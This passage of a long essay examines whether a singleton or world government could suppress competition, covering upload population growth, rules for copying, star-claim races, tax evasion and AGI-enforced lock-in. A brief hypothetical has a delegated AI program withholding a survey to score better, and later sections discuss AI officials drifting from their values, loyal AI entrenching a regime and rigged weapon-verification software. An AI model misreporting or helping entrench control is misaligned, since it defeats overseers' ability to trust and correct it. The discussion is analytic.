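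This objection is a good one if the machine is one agent throughout, but a single program doesn't guarantee that. A machine that governed a planet would probably run as many copies. Those copies share a goal if each aims to keep the peace, but their goals differ from the start if each aims to keep *itself* running, because "itself" refers to a different copy each time. In that case, they have as much reason to fight as any two heirs when computing power runs short.

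The machine might also delegate. Suppose it builds one program to run the harbours and another to protect the fisheries, and scores each on its own results. If the harbour program plans to dredge a bay where fish breed, it may score better by withholding the breeding survey. Human rulers have the same problem with governors. The machine's version would still need to be solved, but it may be easier, because a machine could probably inspect its parts much more closely than any ruler can inspect a governor.

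Parts of a singleton that share the same goals may still fight for control if they hold different beliefs. Two copies of the same mind might both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about whether a dam will hold. Usually they could settle it by exchanging evidence. If they couldn't do so in time, and each thought the other was about to drown a city, both would have a reason to seize the controls. Such delays would be more common between distant settlements.

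The objection also applies to only one kind of singleton. It doesn't apply to a world republic, a human dictatorship or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, all of which depend on many separate minds. It may not even apply to every singleton that relies on a machine, because people could still compete over who instructs the machine.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) might turn into a world government. It tentatively recommends that a coalition of democratic countries run the project under an interim arrangement that gives each country a fixed share of the votes and expires at a set time. Fixed shares should discourage the members from competing for votes while the arrangement lasts. But they would know when it was due to end, and could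 start preparing years in advance for the negotiations that follow.

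## Scarcity under a single peaceful government

People living under a singleton might have to struggle to stay alive even if nobody fought over who controlled it. Suppose a world government has stopped all violence, catches every thief and enforces every contract, but lets people have as many children, or make as many copies of themselves, as they like. Even if everyone obeys the law, most people may end up with barely enough to survive.

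### The Malthusian mechanism

Thomas Malthus, an English economist writing around 1800, argued that higher wages would not last, because workers would raise more children, who would drive wages back down. Suppose a village drains a marsh and harvests a third more grain. Families eat better and fewer children die. When those children grow up, more people share the same fields, and the harvest per head falls to subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself. The village ends up with a third more people, each eating as much as villagers did before.

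DeLong (2026) says in *WEEK 2*, notes for an economic history course, that this is roughly what happened between 5000 BC and 1500, when better technology increased the population but didn't improve lives. But in the comments on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list of ways humanity might avoid subsistence incomes, one reader points out that Tuscany's population didn't regain its 1350 peak until 1850, a slower recovery than the theory would suggest. Hanson replies that income per head barely grew for a million years, as the theory predicts. Wars, epidemics and changes in climate can evidently obscure this pattern for centuries.

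Incomes have risen over the last two centuries because the world economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. He calls the present an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that people don't have the desires that would lead them to leave the most descendants in modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men want that. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

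If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, Bostrom would expect people who wanted large families, or who disliked birth control, to become more common. Customs could spread faster than genes. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children each on average. If every child stayed in the sect and did the same, 1,000 Hutterites would have more than three billion descendants in the tenth generation. (Some would presumably leave, since small families have their attractions.)

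Biology also slows population growth. A couple can have only about one child a year, who then takes about 15 years to grow up. But an uploaded mind could make an adult copy of itself almost at once if it had a computer to run the copy on.

### Eleven months to subsistence

Suppose a million uploads live under the peaceful world government and produce 1,000 times what they need to survive. Output doubles every year, far faster than any real economy has grown, but the number of uploads doubles every month.

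| Month | Uploads | Output, in subsistence incomes | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 million | 1.19 billion | 149 |
| 6 | 64 million | 1.41 billion | 22 |
| 9 | 512 million | 1.68 billion | 3.3 |
| 10.9 | 1.87 billion | 1.87 billion | 1 |

After t months, income per head is 1,000 × 2^(t/12) ÷ 2^t times subsistence, so it falls to subsistence in about 11 months. Starting richer helps very little. If income had begun at a million times subsistence, the uploads would have reached subsistence in just under 22 months.

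The example treats output as independent of the population, although new uploads are also workers. If their work made output double every two months, incomes would still fall to subsistence in about 20 months. Settling space could not keep up with population growth for long either. As Bostrom notes, even settlers who spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially. The volume they could reach would grow with the cube of time, so it would be eight times as large after two centuries as after one, while a population that doubled every year would have doubled another hundred times.

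Once income reaches subsistence, the population can't grow faster than output, because each upload needs a subsistence income to keep running. In this example, output grows by about 6 per cent a month. If 100 uploads each made a copy, there would be 200 uploads and enough income for 106, so 94 would have to stop running.

Most uploads might stop copying themselves because they couldn't pay for the hardware, or they might continue, with as many deleted as created. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think economic pressure could push towards very frequent deletion, because the newest version of a mind can immediately replace an "obsolete" one. A landlord could switch off a computer when the upload renting it stopped paying, while the police made sure that nobody interfered. Uploads would then die through peaceful competition, as people did in the Bengal famine.

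This would happen even if most uploads did not want to copy themselves. If only one in a thousand copied itself, average income would fall to subsistence in about 22 months instead of 11, and by then nearly everyone would be a copy of one of those few.

We can't tell from the average who is poor, because a government that enforces property rights lets some people keep much more than others. Wages fall for everyone, because somebody can profit by copying a digital mind as long as workers earn more than the copy costs to run. Shulman and Bostrom point out that wages could fall to what a digital mind needs, which may be too little to keep a human alive. But people who own land or computers can live on the income from them and need not become poor.

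### Three rules for new people

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that governments would then restrict births, because otherwise a few people who couldn't support their children could bankrupt any welfare system. A government of uploads would face the same choice about copying.

| Rule | Who becomes poor | Who stays rich | What the government must enforce |
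|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income for every new person | Everyone who relies on the payments, including people who made no copies | Owners, if taxes leave them enough | Taxes |
| Endowment from the parent | With a small endowment, families that copy as much as they can and people who live on wages | Owners who make few copies | Proof of funds before each copy, and property rights afterwards |
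| Cap on births | Nobody because of growing numbers, though people without property or work may be poor anyway | Owners, and many workers if the cap is tight | A ban on every unlicensed copy |

Suppose the government takes a tenth of all output and shares it equally. At first, each upload gets 100 times subsistence, but after just over seven months the payment is barely enough to live on. If keeping a human alive costs ten times as much as running an upload, the payments become too small to support humans in less than four months, even if the humans have had no children. With a tax of 100 per cent, the payments would still fall to subsistence for uploads in the eleventh month. The government could spend the money where it did the most good, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that most of it would then go to uploads, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep an upload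 running for a year.

The income guarantee might be sustainable if it went to families of copies instead of individuals. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant proposes treating an upload and all its copies as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income, even if there are 30,000 of them. Making copies would then reduce only that family's income per head. Another participant asks what would happen if a copy changed and wanted to leave the family. The original problem would return if the copy could take a new income with it, but if it couldn't leave, its relatives might be able to mistreat it.

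*Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that requiring parents to endow their copies with property can avoid the Malthusian outcome. How well this works depends on the size of the endowment. Suppose an upload owns property that yields 1,000 times subsistence. If the law requires only enough to keep each copy alive, the upload could divide its property equally among itself and 999 copies, leaving them all at subsistence. If each copy must receive property that yields 100 times subsistence, the upload can endow nine copies and keep the same amount for itself. None of the ten can afford another copy until their property has doubled, which takes a year if it grows with output. Population growth then slows to the pace of output while everyone is still comfortable.

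A neighbour who made no copies would keep a full 1,000 times subsistence under either version, but only if the law kept protecting the property of a rich minority. Uploads would soon outnumber everyone else, and under ordinary democratic rules they could vote to change the property system. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Caplan, in a review on Econlib, gives a reason to doubt that human owners would be safe for long. Uploads could think fast enough to live through about a hundred generations in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, the risk would be around 40 per cent a year.

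Income per head can rise under a cap. If permits let the population grow by 1 per cent a year while output doubles, income per head nearly doubles. But the government has to detect every violation. One upload that secretly doubled its numbers each month would have more than a billion descendants in 30 months, if it had enough computers to run them. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) argues that one such lineage is enough to draw everyone, including people with no interest in reproducing, back into competition for resources, though the competition need not be hostile.

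One commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* compares the problem of illegal copying to cancer. Healthy cells respond to signals to stop dividing, and the immune system kills most of those that don't. The comparison suggests that enforcement is technically feasible, since a government could watch for illegal computers much as the body watches for tumours. But an illegal copy is a person who didn't choose to exist, so deleting it would kill someone innocent, while supporting it would give its parent what they wanted. The government would therefore do much better to prevent illegal copying than to punish it.

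The first scenario listed in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* is a singleton that controls population. The singleton in this example could enforce a cap but has chosen to leave copying unrestricted.

### Whether subsistence lives are worth living

Hanson thinks a future in which most people live near subsistence could still be good. *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of uploads, or "ems", describes a few dense, hot cities where ems work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. Most ems are temporary copies that exist for one short task.

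In passages that Caplan quotes, Hanson argues that these ems need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly interesting, and they could enjoy excellent entertainment in their time off. Poverty would carry little shame because nearly everyone would be poor. Hanson notes that almost every human before the last few centuries lived near subsistence, and that a billion people still did when he was writing. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, he denies that poor ems would be like slaves, since most poor people in history were not slaves.

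Caplan writes that parents who learned their child would earn a subsistence wage would feel worse if somebody added that most animals had lived that way too. *What do poor people think about poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2017) presents survey evidence that people who live in poverty don't share the romantic view of it. This is strong evidence against admiring human poverty, but weaker evidence against Hanson's position, because his ems would be free of many of the things that make human poverty miserable.

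Caplan also asks why the ems' owners wouldn't use pain to make them work harder. Hanson answers that employers today rarely do, which suggests it doesn't work well in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear motivated them very well. A singleton that stopped all violence would stop torture too, as long as it counted ems as people. But an em with no savings might soon be unable to pay for its computer if it quit, so an employer could frighten it quite effectively without violence.

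Even a pleasant life might be too short. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young is a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived much longer. An em that enjoyed an afternoon of work may still have a complaint if it is shut down when the work is done.

Hanson's best argument is that a government can give everyone abundance only by strictly limiting population growth, which leaves the people it prevents from existing with nothing. This will persuade someone who thinks it good to create more happy people, if the ems' lives are happy enough, but not someone who cares only about how well people's lives go once they exist, because on that view nobody loses anything by never existing.

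In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports that he and Hanson both expect the few remaining biological humans to live well above subsistence, while a vast number of intelligent machines earn just enough to keep running. Hanson describes those machines as our descendants, so he thinks of this as a future in which most of our descendants are poor, while Caplan thinks of it as one in which humans are rich.

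### The race for unclaimed stars

A government may prevent theft and still let people waste a great deal racing for things nobody owns yet. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race to claim stars. In the model, settlers land at a star, build an economy and launch "seeds", small ships that can start new colonies. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it.

Suppose a colony has resources R to spend on seeds, each seed costs C, and the colony must launch A seeds for one to survive the journey. The number that survive is then

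G = R/(C × A)

If G were 2, the settlers could leave earlier with fewer seeds, or fly further and lose more seeds on the way. As long as at least one seed survived, they would still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead of settlers who waited. At the front of the race, this continues until G falls to 1, when the settlers have given up all their spare growth for speed and on average only one seed from each star founds a new colony. If just one ordinary seed in a trillion survived the trip, they would use up to a million times as many resources to make a seed that was twice as hard to destroy.

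In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes these settlers as spending little on luxuries and paying little attention to what they leave behind at each star, though he thinks they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. *Space races* points out that the stars in Hanson's model are a short hop apart, so selection has many generations to favour the fastest settlers. If settlers made a few very long journeys instead, there would be far fewer generations, and the settlers might behave differently.

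People who understand the rules may race even without selection. Suppose two citizens of the world government can both reach an unclaimed star system worth 100. A slow ship costs 10, a fast one costs 40, and the law gives the system to whoever lands first. If both send slow ships, each has an even chance of winning and gains 40 on average. But either could switch to a fast ship, win for certain and gain 60. If both send fast ships, each gains only 10 on average, and together they spend 80 to claim a system worth 100. Neither gains by switching back, because a slow ship would arrive second and its owner would lose 10.

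These settlers obey all the laws of their one government, and they race because those laws reward the first arrival. Hanson's model, too, works whether or not the settlers come from rival states. It assumes that settlers differ in their values and can act on them, and that unclaimed stars go to whoever arrives first. Hanson makes the second assumption because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce claims ahead of ships travelling near the speed of light. A singleton that could enforce such claims might still choose first come, first served, perhaps because the rule seemed fair or because earlier settlers had always followed it.

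Now suppose the government draws lots for the system before anyone launches and promises to remove anyone else who lands there. The winner sends one slow ship and gains 90, and the loser spends nothing, so each gains 45 on average instead of 10. The winner might still choose a faster ship to start using the system sooner, but has no rival to beat. This works only if people trust the government to keep its promise when the slow ship arrives, perhaps centuries later.

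The government would also have to choose carefully who received claims. If every new person got an equal share of the unclaimed stars, uploads could gain more stars by copying themselves, and they would race to reproduce instead of racing to travel. The government could avoid this by dividing the claims among the people alive on a fixed date and leaving them to provide for their own copies.

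## Whether a singleton could suppress competition permanently

A lottery for unclaimed stars, a cap on births or a ban on private armies works only while someone enforces it. A singleton could probably suppress almost any contest for a decade, but to suppress one permanently, it would have to keep doing so for as long as anyone could revive it.

### Two ways to steer selection

Bostrom sees only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents from more efficient rivals. A singleton could prevent such rivals from arising, or it could change the fitness function (the rule that determines how fast each type spreads) so that the rivals no longer win.

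A computer can check several times that a copy of a digital mind matches the original before running it, and error-correcting codes can make accidental changes extremely rare. But an upload can still change after it comes into existence. If it installs a new skill, learns a trade or joins a sect, it may come to care only about growth. Bostrom thinks a government might have to ban self-improvement, individual experiments and social reorganisation to rule this out, and he finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

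It would also be too late to prevent highly competitive types from arising, because some people alive today would presumably upload, copy themselves as often as they could and give up all leisure if that helped them multiply. Perfect copying would help them, because their descendants would inherit the same ambition. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove these people from the population, so he calls prevention a "non-starter" as a complete solution. He would still use it against clear dangers, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

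Changing the fitness function means accepting that ruthless types will exist and reducing the advantage that ruthlessness gives them. Bostrom's example is uploads that outsource more and more of their thinking until nobody conscious is left. A government could ban outsourcing, but it would lose a lot of useful work. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that do their own thinking. If the tax is 10, an upload that saves 50 by outsourcing its accounts will still do so, while one that would save only 5 by outsourcing its friendships will not. A government could also limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own, or ban the creation of the most dangerous types.

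Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would prop up the weak, because a society's rules partly determine who counts as strong. For example, a good swordsman has a particular advantage in lawsuits only if duels, rather than judges, settle them.

### A tax over a thousand years

Suppose eudaemonic agents hold 99 per cent of all wealth and their rivals hold 1 per cent. Eudaemonic wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the rivals' wealth by 3 per cent, both compounding continuously. After t years, the ratio of eudaemonic wealth to the rivals' wealth is

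99 ÷ e^(0.01t)

where e is about 2.718. The two sides are equal after about 460 years. After 1,000 years the ratio is 99 to 22,026, so the eudaemonic agents have about 0.4 per cent of the total.

A yearly tax of 1 per cent on the rivals' wealth removes the gap in growth rates, if the government spends the money on something that adds to neither side's wealth. Both sides then grow by 2 per cent a year, and their shares of wealth stay at 99 and 1 per cent for as long as the tax lasts.

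Now suppose a tenth of the rivals, with 0.1 per cent of all wealth, evade the tax completely.

| Years | Eudaemonic share with no tax | Evaders' share with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 89% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 40% | 13% |
| 750 | 5% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 96% |

The tax fails even though it works perfectly on 99.9 per cent of wealth. It would seem to be working for a long time, since the evaders hold barely 1 per cent of wealth after two and a half centuries.

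Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose that each year inspectors find 2 per cent of the evaders' wealth and tax it from then on. If the evaders would otherwise gain 1 per cent a year on everyone else, their share shrinks towards nothing. If 0.01 per cent of taxed wealth also escapes the tax each year, evasion settles at about 1 per cent of all wealth. But if inspectors find only half a per cent of the evaders' wealth each year, the original evaders will hold about 11 per cent of all wealth after 1,000 years and approach half of it in the long run. A singleton can therefore tolerate some continuing evasion as long as it catches evaders faster than they grow, but it can't tolerate a kind of evasion that its inspectors never find.

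A government that started late could still stabilise the shares of wealth. If the rivals already held 99 per cent, a yearly tax of only 0.01 per cent on their wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, would hold both shares constant, because even that small sum would be large relative to what the recipients owned. The difficulty would be political, because the tax would depend on the consent, or at least the obedience, of people who owned nearly everything.

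### Policing in beehives and bodies

Some insect colonies control internal competition in roughly this way. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay eggs if nothing stopped them. A worker who starts laying may replace an average male in the colony with her own son. But she also stops working, so the colony raises fewer of her relatives. In a large colony the gain and the loss balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

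(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is how closely the workers are related to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so r is only about 0.3, and the formula gives 54 per cent.

In a real colony with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays eggs. Other workers kill these eggs, so a worker gains little by laying. When a colony loses its queen, this policing stops and about 40 per cent of workers lay. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with several species of wasp and found that fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective.

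Policing also selects for ways to evade it. Some Cape honeybees lay eggs that escape destruction, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. In one stingless bee, some larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens instead of workers. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers therefore provide good evidence that policing can keep competition very low, but not that it can stop new ways of evading it from evolving.

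The bees have two advantages that a singleton might lack. Honeybee workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so they have a reason of their own to police. A singleton's inspectors would need one too, or they might take bribes. If policing breaks down in one hive, that hive may die, but bees from other hives can take its place, whereas a singleton has no rivals that could replace it.

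Animal bodies have to control competition among their own cells. According to *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, the major evolutionary transitions to new kinds of group required mechanisms that moderate conflict inside the group. When those mechanisms fail in a body, the result is cancer, and the cells that best escape the immune system multiply fastest.

A human body usually keeps tens of trillions of cells in order for decades. Greater size doesn't necessarily defeat the body's controls, since elephants have vastly more cells than mice and live much longer, but don't get correspondingly more cancer. But a body only has to control its cells for one lifetime. Each child starts from a single fertilised egg, and the parent's tumours almost always die with the parent. A singleton meant to last forever would get no such fresh start unless it kept a clean copy of itself to restore.

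### Law at a distance

A singleton spread across space may be unable to enforce its rules in time, because neither its messages nor its ships can travel faster than light. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

Suppose the tax evaders live in a colony 500 light years from the capital and start with 0.1 per cent of its wealth. A report sent on the first day reaches the capital after 500 years, when the evaders hold 13 per cent. The capital's order to stop them arrives another 500 years later, when they hold 96 per cent and may well control the local police. If the colonists are uploads who can double their numbers in a month, even a delay of a few years is far too long.

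A singleton spread across many stars would have to enforce its laws locally, through agents who might defect. Bostrom regards this as a technical problem. He suggests giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require the coloniser to pass that desire on to its descendants. The laws could also require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection kept falling towards zero.

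But better checks can keep the total risk of defection low only if they reduce the risk per ship faster than the number of ships grows. Suppose the first generation launches 100 ships and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of defecting, so the chance that at least one defects is about 1 per cent. If each later generation launches twice as many ships as the last and halves the risk per ship, the chance stays at about 1 per cent per generation and adds up to about 26 per cent over 30 generations. If each generation instead cuts the risk per ship to a quarter, the chance that any ship ever defects stays below about 2 per cent.

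Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay widespread settlement until it had the technology to stay in control. Waiting could be sensible, but the singleton would have to stop anyone from leaving early, and one undetected ship might be enough to found a rival.

### How control might last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues in detail that artificial general intelligence could make an institution extremely stable. It concludes that an institution that gained uncontested military and economic dominance could keep pursuing almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

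The first step is to preserve the values. A computer can store several copies of a law and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a single digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents one earthquake from destroying them all. A government could also store a mind that understood the law and could apply it to cases its drafters had not foreseen.

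Keeping the law intact would do little good if the officials gradually stopped following it. AI officials would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their values. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state, somewhat as animals start afresh from a fertilised egg. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original judge, brief each one differently and see whether they agreed.

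Rulers who don't age could also help by avoiding the succession problem, as Assadi points out. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first. Replacing human soldiers and police with loyal AI systems would probably do more to keep a regime in power, since it would remove the people whose support a coup needs.

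A dominant institution would use surveillance to prevent challenges from everyone else. It could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than they could, so watching its opponents would take little effort. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space.

This surveillance would protect the institution, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone from competition. The tax evaders in the earlier example could grow from 0.1 to 96 per cent of the economy without building a bomb. A singleton would preserve whatever values it started with. It might last for a trillion years while its people competed fiercely, unless those values required it to stop them. Assadi notes that competition may change what people want before anyone can choose the future, in which case a perfectly stable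 singleton would protect the results of that competition.

The claim that officials would stay loyal is less secure than the claim that records would survive. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* treats AGI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings as possible sources of extremely persistent effects, but its author isn't very confident that they will occur. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a later post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the idea that societies could become stable for billions of years one of the weakest parts of the blog's own case.

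### Objections to permanence

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel guesses that futures without reproductive competition will be unstable, since a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to bring it back. This is a strong objection to a world that lacks such competition only because nobody currently wants to reproduce, but it is weaker against a government that looks for such lineages and can stop them. If the government can't stop a lineage, that lineage may grow powerful enough to threaten it, in which case the government was never a singleton in the strict sense. If the government can stop the lineage but doesn't, competition returns while the singleton survives. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a more direct objection to permanent suppression of competition than to a permanent singleton.

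*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that selection favours minds that value intelligence for its own sake, and that even a singleton would still need intelligence. Without rivals, it would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. A ruler that tried to freeze the world and stop thinking would therefore eventually get something badly wrong.

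In a comment on the essay, its author uses the word "Lonelyton" for what amounts to a weak singleton, such as Rome, the Aztec Empire or the British Empire, each of which dominated a smaller world. According to the comment, a Lonelyton must keep becoming more intelligent and capable. Otherwise it stagnates and breaks up, and selection resumes among its parts.

The historical examples are poor evidence about a world without rivals, because all these empires had rivals. Spanish invaders and their local allies, for example, destroyed the Aztec Empire after about a century. The more general argument is stronger, since defeating its enemies can't protect a ruler from every unforeseen problem, and some of those problems may be hard. But a ruler could handle them by staying clever, while still keeping its old values and suppressing competition among its subjects.

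If every real government eventually stagnates, then strict singletons are impossible. A defender of permanence could reply that any singleton that breaks up was only ever a weak one, which is true by definition but doesn't show that a strict singleton can exist. The Lonelyton argument doesn't refute permanence, because it doesn't show that stagnation is unavoidable. It does show that having sole control today is not enough to guarantee keeping it.

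Hanson worries that a world government might decay even if it kept trying to improve. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares systems that renew themselves with systems that rot. Large software systems tend to rot because hasty changes make once-separate parts depend on each other, until further changes are hard to make and programmers start again from scratch. Legal codes seem to become tangled in a similar way, although the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified. Older firms don't die at a higher rate than young ones, but they grow more slowly. By contrast, biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to keep accumulating innovations, even as individual organisms and firms fail.

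Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to, but doesn't claim to know. He wonders whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough. One commenter suggests the central body should handle planet-wide threats and guarantee human rights but leave almost everything else to smaller units, so that one unit could fail without bringing down the rest. That might well make a singleton last longer, but it would do so by keeping some competition inside it.

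Hanson later added a study of real states to the post. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) examined how long premodern states lasted, using methods for studying death in organisms and failure in machines. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. One of the researchers, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, says there that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

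This supports the idea that states weaken from within as they age. Possible causes include environmental damage, growing inequality, greater complexity and institutions that exploit people. But premodern states usually had neighbours, and conquest was one of the ways they ended. An ageing state with no neighbours might remain weak for a very long time without falling.

Permanence depends on how the risk of collapse changes over time. If a government has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in each century, it has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.003 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. At any constant risk, however small, it eventually collapses. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never collapsing. In Scheffer and colleagues' data, the risk levelled off instead of falling towards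 zero, which was low enough for some states to last for millennia but would not allow one to last forever.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a government could reduce the risk in stages, first making itself secure for a few decades, then using that time to make itself secure for a few centuries, and so on. The same arithmetic also gives some reason to expect a stable order eventually. If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. Many weak singletons might therefore rise and fall before one lasted, assuming such a state is possible and the failures left survivors who could try again.

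Even a government with no internal weaknesses might meet alien competitors. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face them in roughly a billion years, so "forever" isn't really the issue. Carlsmith thinks it more natural to suppose that life is very rare and that nobody else is close enough to matter. If Hanson is right, a singleton would eventually face external competition, but it might first suppress internal competition for a billion years.

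### The price of suppression

Carlsmith compares top-level control over which agents may grow powerful to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Such control might lead to tyranny, an incompetent monopoly that keeps out anyone who could do better, or a uniform world in which nobody learns, explores or experiments any more. People who favour it tend to imagine the best version.

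The methods that would make control last could themselves do harm. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution trying to prevent value drift could stop its AI systems from considering any argument that might change their values, and could halt progress in philosophy. It could also stop technological and social change, so that no situation arose that its founders hadn't considered. Such a society could preserve a mistake as reliably as a good law. If AI systems have experiences that matter morally, constantly resetting them might also be a serious wrong.

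A singleton can reduce the downsides of suppression by suppressing less. Bostrom, for instance, would leave harmless non-eudaemonic agents alone. One questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested allowing all values except those of the "locust", an agent that seeks only growth and consumption. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would make the problem smaller, but he thought other competitive advantages might need attention too, such as a willingness to lie or to make others suffer. Each addition to the ban gives the authorities another reason to inspect people's minds and another opportunity to falsely accuse ordinary opponents of having a banned trait.

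Whether suppressing competition is worth the dangers also depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be, which nobody knows. Carlsmith thinks it could plausibly be terrible, and that the best futures would probably require much restraint on locust-like agents despite the dangers. But the better a singleton was at making itself permanent, the harder it would be to undo if it became the kind of oppressive regime Bostrom fears.

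## What this changes in forecasts and judgments about the long-run future

A prediction that a singleton will form is about the number of top-level powers. It leaves open how harshly people will compete, since competition can be mild or harsh in both a singleton and a multipolar world.

### Four combinations

| | Mild competition | Harsh competition |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A world republic lets firms fail, but their workers keep their homes and medical care. Provinces compete for residents, who can move freely. | A world government ranks its provinces by output each year and seizes the farms of the bottom tenth. |
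| Multipolar world | Several powers keep a treaty that limits armies and the copying of digital minds. They compete mainly in trade and science. | Rival empires work their people to exhaustion to build fleets, and enslave whoever loses each war. |

Many worlds would fall between these. A multipolar world is mild only if competition is mild both between its powers and inside them. Suppose two powers agree never to attack each other and to return each other's runaway labourers. The treaty prevents war but leaves the labourers worse off, because they can no longer escape.

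It may also be hard to tell whether a mild world is a singleton. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democracy will still be the best institutions in the far future. They imagine a civilisation of countless planets with many levels of federation, where the broadest levels impose the fewest rules. This civilisation would be a singleton if the top level could stop any member from threatening it, and multipolar otherwise, but a trader on one of the planets might not notice the difference.

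One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue, imagines a coordinating body above small states that compete fiercely, though "hopefully just economic, cultural & athletic" competition. Such a body could exist even if the states also competed in other ways.

### Escaping competitive pressure without a singleton

Assadi thinks there are three ways humanity might avoid an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. One is a world government. The other two, strong coordination among several powers and a strong advantage for defenders, don't need a singleton.

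Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated in the 1970s without an outside enforcer. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots that didn't interfere with each other, and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones over the year. The fishers monitored one another. But they all lived under one government, so their success is better evidence about internal competition than about rival powers. Assadi's other example, the campaign to limit CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), is closer to the case of rival powers, because the states that took part had no government above them.

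Rival powers may struggle to trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the other peacefully hands over 60 per cent of the disputed land. The land makes the stronger country stronger still, and it may come back for the rest. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

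But a country might sabotage such a robot while helping to build it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that seemed to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly accepted fakes. The winner's program altered how much data it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material passed the test. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

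If defence is much easier than attack, people don't need to trust each other. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, could remain hunter-gatherers partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance in space might offer similar protection. One commenter on a talk by Carlsmith puts the chance that space favours defenders at perhaps 80 per cent, and infers that leaving "locusts" (agents that want only to grow and consume) unrestrained might lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. The commenter adds that borders wouldn't protect anyone if someone with few resources could destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay, so there might have to be policing everywhere.

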